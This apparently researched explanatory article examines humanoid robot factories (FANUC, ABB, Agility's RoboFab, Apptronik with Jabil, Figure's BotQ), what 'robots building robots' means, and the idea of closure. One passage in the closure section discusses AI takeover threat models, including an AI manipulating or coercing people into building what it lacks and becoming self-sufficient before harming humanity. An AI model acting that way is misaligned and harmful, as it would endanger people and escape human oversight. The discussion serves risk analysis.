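# Robots building robots: humanoid factories and the distance to a self-reproducing robot industry

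## What it means for robots to build robots

A humanoid robot has arms, hands and a head on a body of roughly human shape, usually on two legs and sometimes on wheels. Several companies have opened plants that make only humanoids, and some of them say their robots will help build more robots. The idea became news in March 2025, when the American company Figure promised in *BotQ*, its announcement of a factory of that name, that its humanoids would build other humanoids before the end of the year.

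The phrase "robots building robots" can describe three different situations. In the first, people make the robots, and robots do the material handling in the plant, such as fetching boxes, loading machines and stacking finished pieces. In the second, robots also do the assembly, using parts supplied by human industry. In the third, robots do all the work needed to make a robot, from mining the raw materials to finishing the machine, including building and repairing the smelters, chip plants and power stations involved.

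Figure said that robots running Helix, its own AI control system, would assemble key components and move goods between stations, with people overseeing them. The company still planned to buy many of its parts from outside vendors. A robot that pushes a trolley through a robot plant builds robots in the same sense that a warehouse worker at a car plant builds cars. The phrase "robots building robots" can describe that kind of work as well as an industry that needs no people at all.

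A self-reproducing robot industry would probably copy itself only as a whole, since no single robot in it could copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated industry, describes something like a set of factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Many of these machines would not be humanoids.

### From ore to a working humanoid

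Making a humanoid starts with mines and wells, which yield iron ore, bauxite, copper, lithium, quartz and oil. Smelters, refineries and chemical works turn these into steel bar, aluminium ingots, wire, plastic pellets and silicon wafers. Other plants use those materials to make components such as bearings, gears, magnets, battery cells, cameras, chips and moulded covers.

The next stage joins components into modules. The most common module is the actuator, the unit that moves a joint, normally a motor with a gearbox or screw, sensors and control electronics. Figure says its supply chain can grow to serve 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, which is about thirty per robot. Hands, heads and battery packs are modules too. In final assembly, workers or machines join the modules into a complete robot. Technicians then calibrate the sensors and check that the robot moves as it should, although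 it makes sense to test motors and battery cells before they are installed. A humanoid plant normally covers only the stages from modules onwards.

Four numbers describe how well such a plant is doing. Stated capacity is the number of robots a company says the plant could make in a year, and output is the number it has made in a given period. Figure's "up to 12,000 humanoids per year" is a stated capacity, not an output. Cycle time is the time between one finished robot and the next when the line is running. A line that runs for 4,000 hours a year has to finish a robot every 20 minutes to make 12,000 of them. First-pass yield is the share of units that pass inspection without rework. If it is 70%, someone has to find out what is wrong with 30 of every 100 robots, and that job is probably harder to automate than assembly.

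How much human labour robots replace depends on which part of the supply chain they take over. Suppose, for illustration, that building one humanoid takes 1,000 hours of human labour, counting miners, chemical workers, machinists, chip-plant technicians, lorry drivers and a share of the work of building their equipment, and that final assembly accounts for 50 of those hours. A company that replaces every assembly worker with a robot can truthfully say that robots assemble its robots, but people still do 950 of the 1,000 hours, or 95%. If the robots only carry parts, and carrying takes 10 of the 50 hours, people do 99%. To halve the human labour in a humanoid, robots would have to do all of the final assembly and another 450 hours of work, most of it in other companies' plants and mines.

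The numbers are made up, and the real split will differ from one robot to the next. But a plant that buys its chips, bearings and steel cannot bring the human labour in each robot close to zero by automating its own floor. The example also slightly understates that labour, because it leaves out the human labour that went into the assembly-line robots, which wear out and have to be replaced.

### Closure

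Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of what is needed to copy a productive system that the system itself can supply. Measured in hours of labour, the hypothetical robot plant with no assembly workers has a closure of 5%.

The concept grew out of a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann set himself in the 1940s. Factories are usually more complicated than the things they make, but living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, von Neumann was looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce too. He presented his theory of self-reproducing automata in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and a fuller version was published in 1966, after his death.

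His simplest model was the kinematic machine, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) explain step by step in the NASA study report *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has an arm, some means of moving around and a memory tape. It picks up a part and checks whether the instructions on the tape call for it. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one in the same way and joins the two. When the new machine's body is complete, the parent copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on.

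Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape to build the new machine's body, then duplicates the tape as a photocopier duplicates a page. Because the tape is copied this way, it doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old objection from sceptics, who had argued that a machine which builds itself must contain a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on forever.

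Nobody built the kinematic machine. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that when a NASA workshop took up the subject in 1979, there was a theory but no engineering design. One possible reason is that, by an estimate in the same book, the machine might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts. Von Neumann had also put off the question of where it would get its energy.

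The model is hard to apply to a robot factory because its sea supplies ready-made parts that are already fairly sophisticated. Von Neumann knew that reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. A humanoid that clicks a battery pack into an otherwise finished humanoid has not done much more. The claim that a machine reproduces itself therefore means very little without a list of what the machine gets from outside.

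### NASA's lunar factory

NASA tried to draw up that list in the summer of 1980, for economic reasons. As Freitas and Merkle recount, the 1979 workshop had compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, both starting from 100 tons of machinery. A factory that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that could also make more factories would need less than 20. Even so, the leaders of the 1980 study, a ten-week meeting at the University of Santa Clara in California, preferred to avoid full self-reproduction as too controversial. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the discussions and insisted on including it, and four participants formed a separate team to study it.

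One of the team's designs starts from a 100-ton "seed" that can make 100 tons of its own components in a year, a replication time of one year. Both figures were working assumptions, and Freitas and Gilbreath describe the detailed estimates behind the design as crude. The seed has mining robots, paving robots, a chemical plant to extract elements from lunar soil, a section that casts and machines parts, an assembly section, computers and a roof of solar cells. The chemical plant weighs between 15 and 76 tons. The assembly robots weigh between 83 and 1,150 kilograms, and the mobile robots for assembly and repair add 4 tons. Assembly therefore accounts for roughly a twentieth of the machinery by weight.

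The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must process materials in every way its own construction requires, generate enough power in the right form, and control the whole process. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth could be closed in matter and energy but still depend on them for information.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was possible, although for factories that made products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth. The engineers called these imports "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little and are hard to make.

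The team's own calculation for materials gave a similar result. To reach a closure of more than 90%, the factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of useful output. Full closure took much more, at 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that complete closure is achievable in principle, but that it may well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest.

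Every machine added to fill a gap in production has parts that some machine must make. Suppose each part requires, on average, r new parts in the equipment that makes it. A list of N parts then grows to N(1 + r + r² + …). If r is below 1, the total is N/(1 − r), which is twice the original list when r is 0.5 and ten times the list when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. A finite list does exist, because the world economy's machines, operated by people, make all of its machines. In 1980, nobody knew how small a machine economy could be and still sustain itself.

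The team also proposed reaching this goal in four phases. In Phase A, a robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies and load its own program into the copy. The copy would then have to build another, as a "Fertility Test". Phase B would add other useful products. In Phase C, the robot would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it would have to make the parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D, it would receive only ore and soil. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the assembly phases, and Phase D to be the hardest. A humanoid factory whose robots did all the final assembly would be somewhere in Phase A.

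NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan, Freitas and Merkle report. Later proposals keep its outline but start smaller. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes a system of about 12 tons that people operate remotely. It cannot fully copy itself at first, but works towards full closure over about 20 years.

### The last few per cent

A factory with 96% closure by mass still depends on outside suppliers, because the missing 4% includes the electronics, and a new factory cannot start without them. The imports also grow with every copy. One 100-ton factory needs 4 tons from outside, and a thousand need 4,000 tons, so whoever supplies these parts can stop the growth at any time.

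Labour poses a similar problem. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how many people a highly automated economy would still need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks this is far too low because the remaining jobs are scattered. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He also doubts that textbooks hold all the knowledge needed to run a chip plant, since much of it is in the heads of people who know one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on such work because it is profitable, and that capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is reasonable for chip plants, where the profits are large, but less obviously right for the thousands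 of mundane suppliers further up the chain.

Closure matters for AI risk because AI systems run on hardware that people make, power and repair. Until closure is nearly complete, an AI that harmed or lost human industry would lose its own supply of chips, electricity and robots. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died, and she argues that AI systems would have to reach that point before wiping out humanity, or they would die out too. According to the technology news site The Sociable, a 2025 study by the research institute RAND similarly lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to threaten extinction. But Cotra notes that an AI could plausibly take control while it still relied on people for physical work, and that it could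 manipulate or coerce them into building what it lacked. Incomplete closure is thus a better argument against early extinction than against an early takeover. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. A good part of the gap comes from their views on robots. Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack good enough brains, while Lee thinks that their hands, batteries and joints are not good enough either.

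## FANUC's factories, where industrial robots already build robots

FANUC, a Japanese company headquartered near Mount Fuji, began using robots in a robot factory in the early 1980s, before the humanoid makers did, and still does. It makes industrial robots, mostly stationary jointed arms, along with motors, machine tools and the electronic controls that run machine tools. The company grew out of a project team formed in 1955 at what is now Fujitsu. It developed its first robot in 1974, according to FANUC America's *FANUC Announces Production of its One Millionth Robot* (2023).

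### From loading machines to assembling robots

In January 1981 FANUC started up a $38 million plant where, according to Freitas and Merkle, robots made other robots with almost no human help. The plant was to have a staff of about 100, and nobody was there for one or two of the three daily shifts. FANUC expected it to make robots and electronic equipment worth $70 million in the first year. The company wanted to reach $300 million with 200 people within five years, partly by using some of the plant's own robots there. A Japanese study supported by the industry ministry between 1973 and 1976 had already proposed a plant in which ten people would replace about 750, and its stated goals included "self-reproduction".

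The robots of 1981 probably did less assembly than this suggests. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) credits the factory with unmanned machining at night. In machining, which means cutting metal parts to shape, a robot mainly loads blanks into a machine tool and takes out the finished pieces. By 1983 FANUC had gone further. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983), a trade journal note, describes a new factory where robots fed the machine tools and also assembled the parts into servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints. Hartley (1983), in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*, also reported that large numbers of robots were assembling motors there.

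Robots began assembling whole robots later. *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System* (Sakakibara, Terada and Ban, 1996) described a two-armed robot that was assembling small robots at a FANUC factory. Force sensors and a three-dimensional vision sensor on its wrists let it correct for parts that were slightly out of place. According to the paper, companies had until then automated assembly far less than machining.

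Freitas and Merkle also repeat a second-hand report that the 1981 plant failed economically, shut down and reopened in a new form in April 1998. FANUC's published timeline doesn't mention a closure, so it's hard to know how reliable the report is.

### What the arms do today

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes robots working at nearly every stage between raw metal and the finished arm. They cast motor parts and trim off the rough edges. An automated warehouse sends other motor parts to lathes, which robots load and unload. Robots also wash, mask and paint. In the plant that makes servo amplifiers, the units that drive the motors, robots carry out every process from mounting the circuit boards to the final test.

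FANUC assembles its robots at its headquarters and at Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. According to its August 2025 corporate profile (FANUC, 2025), large numbers of its own robots do this work in automated assembly systems. The finished robots then travel automatically to a test area, where they go through automatic tests and a period of continuous running before inspection and shipping.

People still work alongside collaborative robots, which are arms that can safely share a space with them, to assemble some of FANUC's other machines. Together they assemble the heavy units of its injection-moulding machines and the spindles of its small machining centres. The moulding machines make plastic parts for FANUC's robots. Modern Machine Shop's *FANUC Announces Production Of 750,000th Robot* overstates the automation, at least for machine tools, when it refers to "fully automated factories" that make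 robots, controllers and machine tools. FANUC says in its 2025 profile that robots automate each process at its Mibu factories, north of Tokyo, but those factories make motors, amplifiers and controllers rather than whole robots.

### How long the lines run alone

Engineers call unattended production "lights-out" because machines can work in the dark. FANUC is the standard example. The American trade association AMT wrote in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (May 2021) that FANUC had operated as a lights-out factory since 2001, building about 50 robots every 24 hours and running for up to 30 days without supervision.

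The 30-day figure probably applies to making parts. FANUC says that "robot cells" that could run unmanned for 720 hours, or exactly 30 days, were first put to practical use in 2002. A cell is a small group of machines that a robot tends. Freitas and Merkle describe the cell that FANUC announced in June 2002 as a machining cell, though they give its unattended running time as 72 hours. In its 2025 profile, FANUC claims only that the machining factory can run without people for long hours, including nights and weekends. The figure of 50 robots a day was also out of date by 2021, when FANUC was making more than five times as many.

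Visitors report seeing very few people. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a 2010 Bloomberg Businessweek article that says you might see four people on a floor the size of a football field, with "basically just robots reproducing themselves". In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring the headquarters site that April, when more than 2,700 robots were working across 20 factories. His group saw only one worker in one of the factories, apparently cleaning or lubricating the machines, and everyone turned to stare at him.

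### Output and staff

Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017) gave FANUC's stated capacity as 6,000 robots a month in December 2017, with a new factory due to raise it to 11,000 from August 2018. ProcessOnline's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* (2021) put output at around 8,000 a month in July 2021, below the capacity of 11,000.

FANUC's production milestones give a rough estimate of its actual output. The company announced its 500,000th robot in December 2017, its 750,000th in July 2021 and its millionth in September 2023. Output therefore averaged about 5,800 robots a month between the first two announcements and 9,600 between the last two. The first average is slightly below the old capacity, even though most of that three-and-a-half-year period came after the planned expansion.

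FANUC had 10,113 employees in March 2025, including 4,793 at the parent company. Both figures include many people who design, sell or repair machines, so they don't show how many work on the robot lines. FANUC has more than 280 service locations and keeps over 3 million spare parts because it promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them. Engineers hold more than 30% of its jobs, or FANUC aims for them to (the English wording is ambiguous).

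### ABB's version in Shanghai

The Swiss engineering company ABB has made similar claims for a robot factory in Shanghai. When construction began, ABB called the $150 million project "a center where robots make robots" and expected to open it in 2021. The factory opened in December 2022, when ABB described it as fully automated. Wessling (2022), in *ABB opens robotics mega factory in Shanghai*, reported that robots there drive screws, assemble parts and handle materials in modular cells instead of on a traditional fixed line.

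Marc Segura, the president of ABB Robotics, said that automation and better processes had saved 50% of the space and raised production capacity by 300% (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce, *ABB unit unveils 'new era of automation'*, 2022). These are company figures, and the 300% refers to capacity rather than output. ABB also planned from the start for people to work in the factory, so "fully automated" evidently doesn't rule out workers on the floor. Its first announcement said the factory would make extensive use of software that lets people and robots work safely at close quarters.

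### Why it worked

An industrial arm normally repeats a motion that an engineer has programmed. It moves to a point, closes its gripper, moves to another point and lets go. This only works if the part is in the same place every time, so when engineers set up the cell, they surround the arm with trays, clamps and feeders that hold each part in position. The sensors on FANUC's two-armed robot let it correct small errors, so parts didn't have to be placed as exactly, but it still built a known product from known parts.

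FANUC also designs its products for automated production, and says it standardises and modularises them as much as possible. It had more than 200 robot variants in 2023, but variants that share modules can share much of the equipment that makes them. Nearly all production is in Japan, and the designers talk to factory staff every day. High volume helps too, since a cell that takes months to set up is easier to justify if it will help make thousands of robots a month.

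Automation quickly gets harder where these conditions are missing. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product, and that jobs such as routing wires were still largely manual. An interviewee in *Lights-Out Automation*, an article in the trade magazine *Assembly*, calls removing the last 30% of human operators "inherently expensive".

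### Why the factories did not multiply

A shortage of something other than robot arms must have limited FANUC's growth. At its 2021 rate, the company could build as many robots in about ten days as its headquarters had in 2014, which was 2,700. The site has probably added arms since then, but even if it had ten times as many, FANUC could match them with less than four months' output. Average output still took several years to rise by two-thirds.

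Setting up new production lines may be one job that still needs people. An arm fixed to the floor can't put up a building, lay cables or install another arm, and somebody has to work out what the new line should do. FANUC's managers added the Mibu site and arranged to assemble robots in two areas based on a demand forecast and because they wanted a backup in case of earthquakes or heavy snow.

FANUC makes more of its own components than most humanoid companies plan to, including motors, amplifiers, castings and sensors, and it builds some of the machines that make them. This puts it well beyond Phase A of NASA's 1980 plan, in which a robot only assembles parts that others supply. But none of the plants on its factory list makes the magnets its motors need, or chips, including the power semiconductors its amplifiers need. These are much like the "vitamin parts" that the lunar factory would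 have imported from Earth.

Robots also wear out. FANUC sells software that predicts failures, but its service staff repair the robots. Service brought in 135 billion yen in fiscal 2024, or 17% of sales. People also design the next generation of robots, and the company spent 46.7 billion yen on research and development that year.

The most direct limit was demand, because having robots on the line gave FANUC no reason to make robots that nobody had ordered. Its annual sales fell by 30% from the year ending in March 2018 to the year ending in March 2020, and FANUC says it reduced its investment in production equipment in response to the trade dispute between the United States and China and the COVID-19 pandemic. Its capital investment dropped from 133 billion yen in the year to March 2019 to 19 billion two years later. FANUC was still planning around orders in October 2025, when it was preparing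 to meet delivery schedules "in case orders improve", according to its *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2025).

Freitas and Merkle set out a theory in which robots that make robots generate their own demand. They lower the price of robots, the lower price creates new uses, and the new uses pay for more automation, which lowers the price again. The reasoning is sound, but the effect can be small. If, for example, assembly labour accounts for 10% of the cost of an arm, automating all of it cuts the cost by at most 10%, once. To keep the price falling, robots would have to take over work further up the supply chain, or the work of installing arms in customers' factories.

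### Would better software have changed this?

People who expect much faster growth can accept this history and reply that FANUC's arms lacked general control software, which AI may now supply. This is a fair reply, because several of the limits above are at least partly software problems. Programming a cell, diagnosing a fault and designing a new model are largely mental work. FANUC's spare capacity also fits this view. In July 2021 it could have built about 3,000 more robots a month than it did, as one would expect if robots were fairly easy to make and hard to put to use. An arm that needed no programming would appeal to many more customers.

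FANUC's robots have done much of the work in its robot factories for decades without setting off runaway growth, so the presence of robots on an assembly line is poor evidence that such growth is near. But FANUC's record can't settle the question, because nearly all of it comes from programmed arms. We can't infer from it how the same factories would have grown with software that could set up a new line.

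FANUC is starting to sell tools that replace some of the programming. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. In October it launched a vision system for machine shops under the slogan "Zero Programming. Just Place the Workpiece," although a person or machine still has to do the placing.

The optimists' reply is weaker against physical limits. A fixed arm can't walk over to install another one, however good its software is, and an AI-run FANUC would still have to buy its chips and magnets. Humanoids might help with installation, but not directly with the need to buy parts. Earlier forecasts also call for some caution. In 1995 the computer scientist Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University expected "95% self-replicating systems" to be within technological reach in twenty years, as Freitas and Merkle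 recount. No such system had been built by 2015.

If AI removes the bottleneck, one early sign should be that robot makers need fewer engineers, installers and repairers for each robot they sell. FANUC's totals show no such change. In the nine years to March 2025, its sales in yen rose by 28%, while its workforce grew by 60%.

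## Agility's RoboFab and Apptronik's plan with Jabil

Agility Robotics, which grew out of research at Oregon State University, calls its plant in Salem, Oregon, the world's first factory for humanoid robots. The plant, RoboFab, makes Digit, which walks on bird-like legs and carries up to 35 pounds. Digit usually lifts totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use, off a shelf and onto a conveyor belt. Agility builds Digit mostly with people and hand tools, whereas FANUC builds its robots with robotic arms and purpose-built cells.

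### A plan for 500 workers

Agility announced the factory in September 2023. According to Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023), the building would cover 70,000 square feet and have the capacity to build hundreds of Digits in its first year. Agility said capacity would later rise to more than 10,000 a year, when the plant would employ more than 500 people. Digits would also work there, moving, loading and unloading totes as they do for customers.

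If 500 people each work 2,000 hours a year, they work a million hours in total. Spread over 10,000 robots, that is 100 hours of human work per robot in that building alone. That figure already accounts for the Digits' help, since Agility planned for them to do some of the material handling alongside the 500 workers.

Even if the robots took over all 100 hours, Digit wouldn't become much cheaper. Santosh Sankar of the investment firm Dynamo went through Agility's financial filings in September 2026. He reports in *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) that the company expects the parts for one Digit to cost $30,000 once it builds 10,000 a year. At an assumed $40 an hour, the 100 hours of work in Salem would add $4,000, so replacing every worker at RoboFab with free robot labour would cut the combined cost by about 12%.

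### Screwdrivers and empty bins

The factory started production late. Salem Reporter's *Salem factory will start producing humanoid robots by the end of the year* (2024) dates the building's opening to late 2023, but the factory still had not begun production in September 2024. Agility had made its earlier Digits in a renovated warehouse in nearby Tangent, less than a quarter of the size.

Bloomberg News visited RoboFab that same month. Its account, reprinted in The Bend Bulletin's *Oregon’s Agility Robotics, maker of humanoid bots, shows off its ‘RoboFab’* (2024), describes one production line out of a possible four, with separate groups of stations for arms, legs, torsos and heads. Most of the parts bins were empty, and engineers were still writing instructions for the workers and choosing their tools. Agility had set aside a large area for adjusting components off the line and another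 for repairing robots that had failed at customers' sites. It expected to finish the plant's first robot in October 2024.

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, called the plant "capex light", meaning it doesn't need the expensive machinery of a car factory. People can put together most of a Digit with screwdrivers and other hand tools. The company's accounts support her description. Sankar puts the whole company's spending on property and equipment at $3.9 million in 2024, when it fitted out the factory, and at about $8 million in total for 2026 to 2028.

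A plant like this is cheap to expand, but every new line needs more trained people. Reaching its stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year therefore depends more on hiring than on the machines already installed. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, each of four lines would have to finish a robot every 48 minutes. Bloomberg noted that the figure depended on massive demand and on Agility learning to build robots quickly.

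Because RoboFab's workers assemble robots by hand, a humanoid with good enough hands could in principle use the same workstations and tools, whereas FANUC's engineers had to build a cell around each arm. But Digit's commercial work has been moving totes, which gives little evidence that it could assemble robots.

### Tens of robots, not hundreds

In July 2024 Johnson still expected rapid growth. Goldman (2024), in *Agility Robotics’ humanoid Digit robot is working hard*, reported that Agility had a "handful" of Digits available, would roll out hundreds, and planned thousands for the following year.

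We can check the forecast for 2025 against Agility's accounts, which were disclosed as part of the company's move to go public. Agility went public in November 2026 by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special-purpose acquisition company (a listed shell that raises money to merge with a private business). The merger required Churchill to file a document called an S-4, containing Agility's accounts, with the American financial regulator.

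Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025. According to Sankar, about $1.55 million came from selling robots, and one of Agility's investors paid most of that, buying five Digits at $210,000 each. At that price, $1.55 million would buy about seven robots.

Sales understate output because Agility keeps ownership of the robots it rents out. Sankar estimates from the accounts that Agility moved roughly $10 million worth of robots from inventory into its rental fleet during the year. If each robot had cost $150,000, the amount Agility expects the parts for its next model to cost at launch, that would be about 67 robots. The true number may well be lower, since Sankar infers that Agility's robots cost well above $150,000 to build in 2025.

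Together, these figures suggest that Agility built tens of robots in 2025. The estimate is rough because it leaves out prototypes and any finished robots still in stock, may include some built in 2024, and would be too low if the books valued robots at much less than they cost to make. But the error would have to be very large for output to have been near the thousands that Agility had planned.

The robots' working hours also point to a small fleet. Agility reports a total of more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). About 32 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would reach that total in one year, and Agility has had several years to reach it.

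Agility's sales then fell to $174,000 in the first half of 2026, according to *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu*, a report on its listing by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. That amount would rent three or four robots for six months at the $8,500 a month Agility plans to charge for its next model. Some of its robots may have been in unpaid trials, so the figure is a poor guide to how many it built.

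RoboFab's workforce is also well short of the plan. Krishna reports in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public* that Agility has around 400 employees in total. That includes the engineers at its offices in Pittsburgh and Fremont, California, so RoboFab must have considerably fewer than the 500 workers Agility planned for it.

### Waiting for Digit 5

This is partly because Agility's largest order is for a robot it is still developing. One customer has ordered 1,000 units of the next model, Digit 5, on a three-year rental contract worth more than $300 million. Agility has not named the customer, and the contract's value depends on meeting milestones, according to GeekWire. DonanımHaber reports that these include the robot's speed, the share of time it is working and how accurately it places objects. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as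 the robots go into service, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than 1,000 ordinary sales.

Agility aims to deliver the first of these robots in the first half of 2027 and to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of that year. In 2023 it had expected Digit to be generally available in 2025. The new model should be able to work next to people without safety barriers, which earlier Digits could not do.

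Money is another limit. Agility has to pay for a rental robot before it earns anything from it, and the parts for 1,000 robots would cost $150 million at the launch price. The company spent $99.8 million in cash on operations in 2025. In the merger filing, management warned that its cash at the time would not last a year. The merger and related deals brought in about $465 million before expenses, according to Gonzales in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*. In June, Agility had expected more than $620 million. It had already received $100 million of the $465 million before the merger closed. The remaining money should cover the parts for the first 1,000 robots, but a fleet of many thousands would need loans or much cheaper parts.

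Agility's own projections would leave much of RoboFab's capacity unused. The merger filing contains an illustrative schedule with about 800 Digit 5 robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035, more than a decade after RoboFab was announced. Agility assumes that each robot lasts five years, so it would have to build all 25,000 between 2030 and 2035. That averages about 5,000 a year, or half of RoboFab's stated capacity.

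The schedule also makes the cost target harder to believe. Agility expects parts to cost $75,000 per robot when it builds 1,000 a year, and $30,000 only when it builds 10,000 a year. If it averages 5,000 a year in the early 2030s, it would reach $30,000 late or not at all, and the higher cost would make it harder to sell enough robots to bring the cost down.

### Do Digits work at RoboFab?

In 2023, Agility promised that Digits would move totes in their own factory. The headline of an October 2024 article, *Inside a Humanoid Robot Factory Where Robots Can Help Build Themselves* (Hughes, 2024), was much bolder, but the article repeated Agility's plan for tote work and described no robot assembling anything.

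There is little sign that even the tote work has begun. Bloomberg's account of RoboFab in 2024 describes only one robot there, which lay on a table without its limbs. Agility Robotics now says on its company page that it assembles Digit at the plant "without heavy industrial machinery". The page has a photograph of people at workstations and no mention of Digits working there. Some Digits may still work there, since a company could easily try out its robots in its own building without announcing it.

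Digit should be able to do the job. Agility says its robots have moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. The farm-machinery maker AGCO plans to try Digit in a Kansas factory from 2027, for tasks including sorting and stacking parts, according to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. The robots still need some human help. Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Salem Reporter that a person can sometimes log in remotely when a robot can't handle a problem.

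A lack of totes to carry may be a better explanation. Sankar puts the cost of building, installing and servicing a Digit 5 at $240,000 over five years, or $48,000 a year. On one full shift, that comes to about $23 an hour, close to the $24 to $28 he estimates for a warehouse worker. Agility could therefore roughly break even by using a Digit in its own plant if the robot worked as fast as a person and had a full shift of carrying to do. A factory that finishes one or two robots a week probably doesn't have that much to carry.

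Robots are therefore less useful on the factory floor when output is low, and could be more useful in a busier plant. RoboFab's output is low because Agility needs a finished Digit 5, customers who will keep paying for it and money to build the fleet. Using Digits to move totes in the factory would help very little with any of those.

### Apptronik, Jabil and "Apollo to build Apollo"

A humanoid company can also hire a contract manufacturer, which builds products that other companies design and sell. One such manufacturer, Foxconn, led the $201 million private investment in Agility that accompanied its merger. Nicolas Sauvage, whose firm TDK Ventures also owns a stake in Agility, told ION Analytics that partnerships with contract manufacturers could play a significant role as humanoid makers move beyond prototypes.

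Apptronik, which came out of a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, develops a humanoid called Apollo. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with Jabil, an American contract manufacturer with more than 100 sites. Jabil (2025) said it would make Apollos and also test them in some of its plants, including on the lines that build Apollo, "paving the way for Apollo to build Apollo". The two companies did not state a capacity, a starting date or the number of robots.

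Jabil listed six tasks for the robots: inspection, sorting, kitting, lineside delivery, fixture placement and sub-assembly. Sorting, kitting (gathering the parts for one unit into a tray or box) and lineside delivery (bringing parts to the workers who need them) are all material handling. Fixture placement presumably means setting parts into the clamps that hold them for the next operation. Only sub-assembly involves joining parts, and Jabil did not specify which parts or how much of the joining the robots would do. It described the robots as supporting its existing workforce.

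Apptronik's plan with Jabil was still more ambitious than Agility's plan for totes, but it was for a pilot and included no results. Automation World's *Jabil to Deploy Apptronik's Robots in its Manufacturing Operations* (2025) described Apollos helping to build Apollos as the eventual outcome, after a period of testing and training.

Newly made Apollos would do these jobs before they went to customers, so the work would double as a final test. FANUC also runs its finished arms for a while before shipping them, but in a separate test area. Apptronik would get some useful labour from the test, along with data for improving the AI models that control the robot.

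If an Apollo took 100 hours of work to assemble, as the plan for RoboFab implied for a Digit, a new robot working 20 hours a day could work that many hours in five days. A one-week test would then provide enough labour to build the next robot, provided that the new one could do every job on the line at human speed. If it could only carry parts, it would soon run out of work, and people would still have to drive the screws.

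Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, hoped for a "flywheel effect" in which Apollos that move materials and do assembly work help to make humanoids common. If assembly labour is close to the 12% of cost implied by Agility's targets, robot workers would lower the price only slightly. Apptronik also said that its latest actuators have far fewer components and take less time to make, and those savings could easily matter more than any from using robots for assembly.

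## Figure's BotQ

Figure builds its own robots, whereas Apptronik has hired a contract manufacturer. Figure's plant, BotQ, is on its campus in San Jose, California. In November 2026 Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company had made its 1,000th Figure 03, the current model, which puts BotQ far ahead of RoboFab. But there is no good evidence that Figure's humanoids have started to build other humanoids, as the company had promised for 2025.

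### The plan of March 2025

BotQ's stated capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year covers only its first production line. Figure expected its suppliers to be ready for 100,000 robots within four years. *Figure AI Plans to Ship 100,000 Humanoid Robots Over Next Few Years* (Hughes, 2025) had already reported in February 2025 that Adcock said Figure might ship that many over four years. By October 2025, 100,000 robots had become a production goal for the plant.

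Making 100,000 robots in four years means averaging 25,000 a year, about twice the first line's stated capacity. The goal therefore depends on lines that Figure had yet to build. Even the first line was at an early stage in March 2025, when Figure was still running initial tests of its production processes, according to heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*.

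If humanoids carried parts between stations, Figure would not need conveyor belts, which are bulky and hard to rearrange. Figure expected the number of humanoids on the line to grow substantially after the first year.

### From machined parts to moulded ones

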